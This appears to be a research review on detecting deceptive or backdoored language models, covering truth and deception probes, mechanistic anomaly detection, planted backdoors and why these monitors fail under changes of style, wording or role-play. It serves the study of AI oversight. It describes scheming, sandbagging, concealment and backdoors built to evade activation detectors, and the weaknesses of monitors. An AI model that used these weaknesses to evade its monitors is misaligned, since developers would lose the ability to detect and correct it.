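The first test used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. In one version, the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution reduced most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense reduced it by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's view is more prominent to the model than punctuation or grammar.

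The results on natural text are more worrying because nobody had inserted anything into it. In the dataset of politicians' statements, accuracy was unrelated to political leaning. Yet when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of principal components matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Using the easy labels, alone or with CCS, did not prevent this. On comments from a news site, the ensembles failed too. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except one that relied on prompting matched whether it was toxic at least about as well as whether it was explicit.

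#### Training sets with hardly any failures

A developer who wants to catch rare catastrophes will have training data in which almost everything is safe. The normalisation step in CCS then becomes a problem. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and a share c of the claims in the training set are correct. Among the texts that end in "Yes", the average of this coordinate is 2c − 1, and normalisation subtracts it. The variance that remains is

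1 − (2c − 1)² = 4c(1 − c)

If half the claims are correct, the variance is 1. If 99% are correct, it is 0.04, and many other features will vary more. If all are correct, normalisation removes the truth feature completely.

On the maths problems, CCS and the principal-component method did become much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did as well as on a balanced set or better, even though the formula gives zero variance in both cases. Canavan and colleagues did not expect this result, which suggests that real activations are more complicated than the single coordinate assumed here.

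They also used records of an AI agent doing system-administration tasks in ten commands. In the malicious records, the agent also downloaded and ran dummy malware. This is the closest of their tests to a high-stakes failure. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the same method on the smaller model.

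A probe trained on which of two numbers is larger picked out malware with an AUROC of 0.87. This is striking, and it is some of the best evidence that large models have a general truth direction. The other methods scored 0.75 or below, so adding the CCS loss to the easy labels apparently made the probe worse on this task. An AUROC of 0.87 is still far too low for a monitor. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to catching about 23% of malicious records at a 1% false positive rate. The records also had a giveaway, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe ones and in none of the malicious ones.

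#### Questions without an answer

The third dataset mixed the maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These normative claims have no correct label. A good probe should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to opinions. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained a supervised probe on the correct labels for the maths and gave every normative claim a target of 0.5. They call this probe a ceiling because it uses information that the other methods lack.

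They measured confidence by how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. Let V₁ and μ₁ be the variance and mean of the scores on maths, and V₂ and μ₂ those on opinions. Then

relative confidence = ½V₁ / [½V₁ + ½V₂ + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)²]

In these examples, half the maths scores are +1 and half are −1. The result is 1 if every opinion scores 0, and 0.5 if the opinion scores are also split evenly between +1 and −1. If every opinion scores 3, the probe has learned to tell politics from maths, and the result is 0.18.

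The supervised probe did well, so the activations contained the necessary information, though the probe may simply have detected political text, which looks nothing like a maths solution. Several of the other methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none had a relative confidence of 60% or more. If the two averages are equal, the scores on political opinions were therefore spread at least four fifths as widely as the scores on maths.

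The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated maths from politics. One prompting method repeatedly had the model label examples and put those labels into new prompts. According to the blog post, it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that techniques based on the two hopes sometimes improved on existing methods, but that no technique dealt reliably with the obstacles. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Their easy questions also differed from the hard ones much more than in the quirky-model experiments, where both came from the same task. A developer who had simpler power-plant commands to label might do better than one who had only comparisons of numbers.

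### When the model does not know

A probe cannot read a belief that the model does not have. Burns and colleagues say that a model must be able to evaluate a statement and must actually do so as it reads, and that it is unclear when either condition holds. Writing the question into the text, as contrast pairs do, can prompt the model to consider whether the turbine blade will crack. But the probe reads a single pass through the network. If the model could work out the answer only with several pages of calculation, its activations at the word "Yes" may not contain that answer. Canavan and colleagues also had their models judge each statement without written reasoning.

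The tested probes gave confident scores to political opinions, which have no right answer. This is dangerous in cases people cannot judge, because they cannot tell whether a confident score reflects knowledge or a guess. If a probe gave a middling score whenever the model did not know, the developers could block the commands and investigate.

Other researchers no longer assume that a belief corresponds to one fixed direction. Some train a decoder, a second model that interprets the activations, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes. That paper proposes training an additional persona inside the model itself to report the model's knowledge, with access to its internal state. Both approaches are more flexible than a linear probe, which could help with complicated beliefs but also makes it easier for them to learn to give the answers people would like to hear.

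In the experiments with CCS, the quirky models and the three obstacles, no model was trying to defeat the probe. The experiments also all depended on test labels, which developers will not have for the cases that matter most. Canavan and colleagues give the example of an AI that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. In that case, they write, developers might not discover that their method was inadequate until it failed catastrophically.

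## The case for flagging abnormal processing

In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers learn how a model produces its outputs on inputs they trust, then flag any output it produces in a different way. This requires neither a truth direction nor examples of failure.

In the task Erik Jenner describes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, developers assume that the model behaves normally on the trusted set and must sort untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. They can study the untrusted inputs while building the detector, but they have no labels for them.

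### Good footage for the usual reason

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's work on the SmartVault. Suppose the diamond really stays in the vault in every trusted case. The predictor then forecasts millions of pixels that show the same diamond from several angles in every frame. Something in its weights must account for this pattern. Perhaps the predictor represents a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the cameras the same way at every moment. When the predictor forecasts good footage for a new plan, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast.

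If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber built an object that reflects light as the diamond did. If the robber tampers with the cameras, the cameras no longer record light from the atoms. The center argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would not fit the explanation. A diamond normally persists because small disturbances do not rearrange its atoms, but in the replica case a huge disturbance happened to put identical atoms back.

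In the general version, f(x) is a number such as the predicted probability of good footage, and E[f] is its average on the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in f on trusted inputs. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs instead. But a model can process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary input in a strange way. For example, a language model might write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may not know the fact, or it may know it and judge that the character would not. The story could be the same in both cases.

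The same approach might catch a model that behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. On trusted inputs, the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the world. Once it starts to lie, its answers vary with its strategy. A detector that picked up this change would need no examples of betrayal. However, the model pursues its own goals in both cases, so explaining its honest answers as "it did what served its goals" would cover the betrayal too. The explanation has to include why honesty served those goals.

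### Distance from ordinary activations

Nobody can yet extract such explanations from a large model. Most practical detectors assume instead that abnormal processing produces unusual activations. A simple one records the activations on trusted inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then scores a new activation a by its Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

If the coordinates are independent, D² is the sum of ((aⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)² over all coordinates, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. The detector therefore measures how many standard deviations the activation lies from the trusted average.

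The research group EleutherAI has a dataset of questions about whether a city's population exceeds some number. Its trusted questions are those that count as easy, which are about large cities. Suppose one coordinate of the activations tracks the base-10 logarithm of the population, and another tracks the method the model uses to answer. Suppose also that, on the trusted questions, the first has a mean of 6 (a million people), the second has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

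| Question and method | Activation | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| City of a million, usual method | (6, 0) | 0 |
| City of a million, faulty method | (6, 1.5) | 3 |
| Town of 10,000, usual method | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Town of 10,000, faulty method | (4, 1.5) | 5 |

Any threshold that catches the faulty method on a large city also flags the honest answer about a small town. Small towns and the faulty method are both missing from the trusted set, and nothing in the data shows which one is harmless. EleutherAI's plots of real activations from the middle of Mistral 7B show a somewhat similar pattern. The direction of greatest variation separated faulty from normal answers, and the next one separated harmless hard questions from the trusted ones. EleutherAI suggests this second direction may track population.

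The Mahalanobis detector can also miss faults because real activations have thousands of coordinates. Suppose there are 4,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and a fault shifts just one of them by three standard deviations. A probe trained on labelled examples of the fault could learn to read that coordinate and reach an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis detector's score, D², sums the squared deviations of all 4,000. On trusted inputs, D² averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of about 89, and the fault adds only 9 on average. The detector's AUROC is therefore 0.53, barely better than chance.

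### Alice, Bob and two language models

EleutherAI tested such detectors on the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and use a faulty rule for Bob. The detectors were trained only on Alice's easy questions, then tested on separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's. EleutherAI reports that a simple detector in the 2023 work reached an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned the quirk well. But all the trusted prompts contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting a different name.

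The researchers then made the test harder by using several names for each type of character and testing the detectors on names that did not appear in the trusted set. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector now averaged 0.87.

Another detector reached 0.94, but it used the whole unlabelled test set. It finds directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones, so it works best when anomalies are common. If a share r of the inputs is anomalous and shifted by δ standard deviations, the extra variance in that direction is r(1 − r)δ². With δ = 3, this is 2.25 if half the inputs are anomalous, but 0.0009 if one in 10,000 is. A developer who wants to stop the first catastrophic action needs a detector that can score a single input.

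*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compares Mistral 7B with the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC over the paper's detectors.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
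| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

The last three rows are weak evidence about detection on Llama, because Llama had not learned to treat the two types of character differently on the test questions. The population and sentiment results are more worrying, because Llama switched to Bob's rule there and the detectors were close to chance on average.

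EleutherAI explains the difference by how far apart the two contexts lie in the activations:

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations in the two contexts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. The example with 4,000 coordinates gives a similar pattern if each has a variance of 1, with an AUROC of about 0.62 when S is 0.01 and above 0.99 when S is 0.1. The three-standard-deviation fault has an S of only 0.002.

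This explanation is convincing, but it does not help developers predict whether a detector will work, because computing S requires examples of Bob's behaviour. High separation also does not prove that reasoning is abnormal. Mistral had largely failed to learn the quirk on modular arithmetic, yet detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. They may have responded to the type of name rather than to a different way of working out the answer.

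EleutherAI also tried features that are closer to the reasons for an answer. They estimated how much the answer would change if the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, were replaced by its average. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations, though they sometimes succeeded where the simpler detectors struggled, as on the sentence-implication task with Mistral.

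Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". They think the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests. EleutherAI called its Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

### Correlated responses to changed weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether the model's output on a new input depends on its weights in the same way as its outputs on trusted inputs. They do not compare activations. Their method has three steps.

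1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, while staying close to the original weights and keeping the loss on trusted data low.
2. After each change, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. For each of them, the target is the answer that the original model gave, so the method needs no correct labels.
3. Correlate the losses on the new input with those on each trusted example, and flag the input if the average correlation is low.

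Suppose four changes to the weights give a trusted example losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If a new input has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, which suggests that the model uses the same mechanisms for both inputs. If the new input's losses are instead 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.

The theory behind the method uses gradients, which describe how a loss responds to small changes in the weights. If g is the gradient for a trusted example and g′ the gradient for the new input, the covariance of their losses is approximately

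gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where H measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure. A hidden backdoor must leave normal performance intact, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to use directions in which the trusted loss is nearly flat. Its gradients then overlap little with those of trusted examples. They confirmed this pattern in a small image classifier, but the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks.

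They mostly tested the method on planted backdoors. In one test, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to give a hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger string. Their method reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every stage of training they checked, while the Mahalanobis detector's rose from 0.78 to 0.94. A harder backdoor had no fixed trigger and instead made the model give the hostile reply if the user's biography described a software engineer. Their method scored 0.98, the Mahalanobis detector 0.55 and the best alternative 0.76. Their method also worked on a backdoor trained to evade detectors that read activations.

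These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the tests were different. Keenan and colleagues did try a quirky model, and a version of their method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, they used only addition, where simpler detectors can also be nearly perfect, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. More broadly, Jenner points out that backdoors are limited as stand-ins for betrayal because researchers train the model to behave badly, whereas a scheming model might do so for the first time in deployment. A model that used its ordinary coding skills to write a vulnerability might also depend on much the same weights as when it writes honest code.

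The method does not solve the problem of harmless novelty, since in image models it also separated unfamiliar kinds of pictures from familiar ones. It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only to check the inputs that detector flags.

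### Obstacles to a general solution

The Alignment Research Center says it does not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". Even with such a definition, finding the explanation for a large model's behaviour may be infeasible, and Christiano sees a good chance that it will prove impossible.

A trusted set may also contain a little unnoticed tampering, in which case the best explanation of the trusted footage includes tampering. The center proposes treating rare explanations as if they were bad. In a simple version, the trusted footage has several separate causes, and developers believe that bad causes account for at most a share ε of it. The detector then flags any footage whose cause accounts for no more than ε of the trusted set, because that cause could be bad.

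Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 95% of trusted cases, a lock stops the robber in 4%, a guard does so in 0.9%, and tampering produces the footage in 0.1%. With a threshold ε of 0.2%, the detector flags only tampering. With ε at 1%, it also flags the cases where the guard stopped the robber. Developers therefore need either a very clean trusted set or a tolerance for false alarms about rare but legitimate causes.

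A more serious difficulty is that the detector may flag a new but legitimate solution as readily as tampering. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, an AI that stops a robber with a clever defence also produces good footage for an unusual reason. Researchers who have worked on the theory disagree about how often this would cause false alarms. One expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar type of drill, while others think it would take something much stranger.

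The center's most promising answer uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In both the quiet cases and the clever defence, the two readings are good because the diamond is safe, whereas tampering produces good readings in a different way. The detector could therefore look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, and accept any plan that leads through that point. Whether this works depends on how researchers eventually define explanations, so the center has mostly set it aside.

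### Wider coverage and more false alarms

An anomaly detector could catch an attack that the builders of a coup probe never imagined, if the attack changes the model's processing enough to stand out. But the detector also responds to other kinds of novelty, while a probe trained on failures can learn to ignore differences unrelated to failure.

Suppose a model takes 100,000 actions, of which 5,000 are harmless but unlike anything in the trusted set, and auditors can check 1,000. If the detector ranks these 5,000 above all the ordinary actions, and a catastrophic action gets a score typical of the 5,000, the auditors have about a 20% chance of checking it. That is twenty times the chance with a random audit, but lower than the roughly even chance Roger guessed for a coup probe. If people cannot judge the flagged actions, blocking all 5,000 would remove 5% of the model's work, probably including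 many of the new solutions that developers wanted a capable model to find.

Jenner notes that developers without a full set of failure examples may still have cases of failed tampering, a few real anomalies or some written examples, which more specialised methods could use. Dirtiness probing and exclusion fine-tuning already combine the idea of abnormal processing with untrusted data or measurements. Keenan and colleagues suggest that developers who have collected anomalies could also flag inputs whose losses correlate with those of the known anomalies.

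## Does a probe learn the failure or the look of its examples?

A probe trained on written examples of coup attempts may respond to the attempts themselves, or to something the examples share, such as a dramatic tone or the word "permissions". Testing the probe on held-out examples from the same collection cannot show which, because they contain both the failure and those shared features. Researchers can find out by changing one and keeping the other. People who trust probes expect the results in the third column of the table below, and sceptics expect those in the fourth.

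| Change to the test | Example | If the probe learned the failure | If it learned the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| New surface, same failure | The same backdoor in another programming language, with terse comments | It still flags the action | It misses the action |
| Same surface, no failure | A harmless change to permissions, written up like the training examples | It lets the action pass | It flags the action |

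Many studies only test a probe on a new dataset. This changes the surface and the failure together, so it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in accuracy. Roger's theft probe kept working when he changed the surface, but he did not try it on harmless text about theft. Most of the later evidence comes from deception probes, because researchers can easily make a model lie and can check the lie against known facts.

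### Instructions to be honest or dishonest

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained them on Llama-3.3-70B with a method that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe and reuse:

1. Take a true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
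2. Insert it as the model's reply under two system prompts. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a dishonest person.
3. Ignore the last five tokens, so that the probe reads "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.
4. Train a logistic regression on the activations at the remaining tokens to predict which prompt the model had.

The reply has the same words in both versions, so the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed in the model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on very different material, including role-play in which a character has a reason to lie, a simulated trader who conceals insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, which is good evidence that the probe learned something more general than a quirk of the examples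 about simple facts. But the probe also flagged some completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

The results were much worse on a smaller model. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of prompts on Gemma 2 9B and found an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, with 0.518 on sandbagging. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and on the part of it where the lies concern facts the model knows, the AUROC was only 0.374. A score so far below chance suggests the probe responded to something more common in the honest answers than in the lies.

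### Three causes of failure

A deception probe can fail on new data because it learned a spurious feature, because the new data contain a different kind of deception, or because the model does not represent the deception. Training a second probe on labels from the new data can help narrow down the cause.

| Cause | Result of the fresh probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | It works, and a probe trained on the old data could work too if it used other features | More varied examples, including harmless ones that look like failures |
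| Different kind of deception | It works, but no probe trained on the old data does | A separate probe for each kind |
| Failure not represented | It does no better than a classifier that reads only the text | A more capable model, or evidence from outside the model |

When Natarajan and colleagues ran this check, their fresh probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so missing information does not seem to be why the Apollo-style probe did badly there. The check is not conclusive, since a fresh probe can also learn spurious features of the new data.

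### Wording, style and obedience

Probes for malicious requests provide the clearest case of a spurious feature. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activation at a prompt's last token to separate malicious requests from everyday ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the probes flagged only 0% to 17% of them.

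Wang and colleagues also varied the surface features of prompts while keeping them harmful. Classifiers trained on one collection of malicious prompts caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other collections. These figures depend on the threshold, which may have been badly set for the new prompts even where the classifiers still ranked them fairly well.

The everyday prompts in the training data were worded differently from the malicious ones, so training did not penalise the classifiers for relying on phrasing. Builders of coup probes could reduce this problem by adding harmless actions that resemble attacks to their training data, such as routine changes to permissions, logging and access controls.

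Deception probes can be just as sensitive to style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. A linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's, a robot's or a poet's. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 on the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and to 0.485 on the largest (27 billion). Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and so overwrite more of what the probe had learned to use.

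On the largest model, a new probe trained on data that included answers in four of the styles had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the fragility came entirely from narrow training data, but the new probe also read layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without any varied styles already reached 0.921 on the same four test styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change of layer, and varied training added only 0.062. Varied data could still help a developer train the probe and choose the layer, but the experiment does not show that varied data alone fixes a probe that fails on unfamiliar styles.

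Another of Kumar's results makes it less clear what the repaired probe detects. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had answered truthfully despite the instruction to lie. The probe flagged these answers as reliably as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both groups. It therefore detects that the model has been told to deceive, whether or not the model does so. Kumar points out that this could still be useful if the probe reads an intention to deceive. But we can't tell from the data whether it reads that intention or only the presence of the instruction, and a model that decides by itself to deceive its developers will have no such instruction in its prompt.

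In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which the truth conflicts with three features that usually accompany it.

| What a probe might track instead of truth | How the test separates the two |
|---|---|
| How likely the model finds an answer | Earlier questions in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes more likely than a true one |
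| What the model's persona believes | The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Whether an answer obeys instructions | For 7 + 6, the wrong answer "[11]" has the requested square brackets and the right answer "(13)" does not |

Each of the eight earlier probes they tried failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts with added answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. This suggests a probe can learn to ignore a misleading feature if the training data separate that feature from the truth. However, the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests, and developers cannot list every feature that might mislead a probe in deployment.

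Confusion between honesty and obedience may also explain the score of 0.374 on MASK. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the Apollo-style probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

A test on a new topic can still contain such a feature. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. Every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

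Role-play also complicates what counts as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a conspiracy theorist's false claims as lies even when the model is only playing the part, because the claims contradict what the default assistant would say and could still mislead users. Natarajan and colleagues expect AI companies to want probes that don't flag harmless role-play. Whether a flag on role-play is a false alarm therefore depends on the definition of deception. Coup probes avoid some of this problem, since a backdoor does the same damage whichever character the model is playing.

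### One kind of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues think a single probe for all deception is the wrong goal. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts for 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. That conclusion may be right, but the design would produce a similar result even if it were wrong, because both classes contain the same facts and differ only in their instructions.

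They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery. Their best general-purpose probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers used the test labels to choose. The smallest dataset has only 54 examples, so picking the best of many probes would improve the score somewhat even if all of them were equally good.

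Two further checks suggest that the gain is not all luck. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. The researchers also wrote new scenarios for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the Apollo-style one in 12 of 16 cases. But the specialised probes closed only about a third of the gap between the Apollo-style probe and the near-perfect fresh probes. On MASK's known facts, the best specialised probe reached 0.697. Either naming the kind of deception is not specific enough, or the fresh probes partly relied on the look of each dataset.

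Kumar's tests of transfer between datasets also suggest several kinds of deception. The table gives AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed falsehoods | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed falsehoods | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Choosing a better layer for each test did not improve these scores. A score of 0.15 means that the probe usually ranks lies below honest answers, so the two datasets must share some feature that goes with lying in one and with honesty in the other, as we would expect if the probe had learned a misleading feature. Kumar reads the results as evidence that different kinds of deception occupy separate regions of the activations, but if the directions were unrelated, the scores would be near 0.5.

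Kumar also argues, less convincingly, that there is no single deception direction, because probes limited to the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. But every linear probe uses a single direction, w, even if w combines many components, and the full linear probes reached at least 0.998. One direction was therefore enough within each dataset, though it wasn't the direction of greatest variation.

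*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides better evidence that different deception tasks have something in common. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play deception with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on sandbagging and two insider trading tasks. Ordinary probes had AUROCs of 0.606 on sandbagging, 0.706 when the simulated trader concealed the trade in a report, and 0.874 when it concealed the trade under questioning.

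The researchers then described each activation by its position along the 100 directions in which the role-play data varied most. They used a search procedure to pick a few of these directions and trained a probe on the role-play data using only those. With 8 to 15 directions, this probe did almost as well as one trained on the new task, reaching 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play data were therefore enough to train a fairly good probe, but the ordinary probe had given weight to the wrong directions. Keeping only the directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily did not help.

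The search needed labels from the new task to choose the directions. To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples at the two ends of each direction and asked it to rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one from the search. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap. This is useful progress on recognisable failures, but the language model's ratings cannot show whether a direction carries over to cases that neither the model nor a person can judge.

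In the October 2026 replication in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the deception probes' scores depended heavily on how similar the test was to the training data. Three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on examples like those in training, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. One of these, AI Liar, has the same structure as the training data. The question and the answer stay the same, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the other, Roleplaying, the scenario stays the same and the answers differ, and the best probe scored 0.706. Roleplaying supplied 742 of the 796 new examples, so it dominates the combined score.

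Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The replication scored lower, and its paper's suggested explanation is that the 8-billion-parameter model it used was too small. Model size may well contribute, but when McKenzie and colleagues used the same probe design on models of both sizes to detect high-stakes conversations, AUROC rose only from 0.887 to 0.916. The gap between the two Roleplaying scores is about nine times as large, so if model size explains it, detecting deception must depend on size far more than detecting high stakes does.

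### Errors the model may not represent

In all these deception tests, the model had access to the truth. But when an AI designs a command sequence for a power plant and overlooks a crack the sequence will cause, its activations may contain nothing about the crack. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that may be of this kind, made by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems.

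They stopped each attempt at various points and had the model continue from there several times. Let V(t) be the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer, with step 0 as the problem before any reasoning. The best reachable value at step t is

V*(t) = the largest V(t′) for any t′ ≥ t

so it can only stay level or fall as the attempt goes on. An attempt counts as unrecoverable once V* is at or below 0.1. This gives three types of failure, illustrated here with invented numbers.

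| Type of failure | Definition | V at steps 0 to 4 | V* at steps 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Unrecoverable from the start | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| PIT | Recoverable at first, then unrecoverable from some step onwards | 0.75, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Near miss | Recoverable throughout, although the answer was wrong | 0.75, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.75, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |

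The decisive step in the PIT is step 3. Step 1 also has a value of 0, but the attempt recovered from it.

The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 on both models, while a classifier that used simple features of the text, such as sentence lengths and signs of backtracking, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. On the larger model, the probe missed 47% of near misses but 81% of PITs and about the same share of capability gaps. A plausible explanation is that the activations still reflect uncertainty when the model could easily have answered correctly, but look much as they do for a right answer once it has settled on a wrong approach.

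However, the researchers found that much of the difference between PITs and near misses came from factors such as problem difficulty and length. When they held these factors constant, the difference shrank from 34 percentage points to about 12. A second probe, trained to predict how often continuations would succeed, ranked PITs below near misses, the reverse of the first probe's order. Both probes read the same activations, so those activations contain at least some information about the type of failure.

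Finding the decisive step was harder. On the smaller model, none of ten training runs produced a probe that beat always guessing the step a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt. Subhnil and colleagues warn that their labels come from only a few continuations per step, and that in about half of the attempts the activations for the final step came from an earlier one. The model may not represent these errors, but noisy labels and misplaced measurements could also explain the results.

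Developers need a different response to these errors than to lies. If the model doesn't know about the crack, a better lie detector won't help, but repeated attempts or a separate model might. Subhnil and colleagues located the decisive step in about 80% of PITs by sampling continuations, but this figure is too high because the same samples had defined the right answer. The method also requires an answer that someone can check, so it doesn't work in cases people cannot judge.

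### From recognisable to unjudgeable cases

Success on new recognisable data makes a probe somewhat more credible even for cases people cannot judge. Suppose that before any test there is a 60% chance that the probe has learned the look of its examples, a 20% chance that it has learned the failure, and a 20% chance that it has learned what a careful person would conclude. Suppose also that a probe that has learned the look has a 10% chance of passing a demanding test on new data, and that a probe that has learned either of the other two has a 90% chance. If the probe passes, the three probabilities become 14%, 43% and 43%. The last two remain equal because the test cannot distinguish between them, which limits how much credibility a pass can add.

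The chance that the probe works on cases people cannot judge has then risen from 20% to 43%. More tests of the same sort can bring it close to 50% but no higher, because in all recognisable data the failure is present exactly when a careful person would conclude that it is. The tests by von Klinski and colleagues can detect a probe that follows a persona who is wrong about known facts, but not one that follows a person who is right about everything the testers can check.

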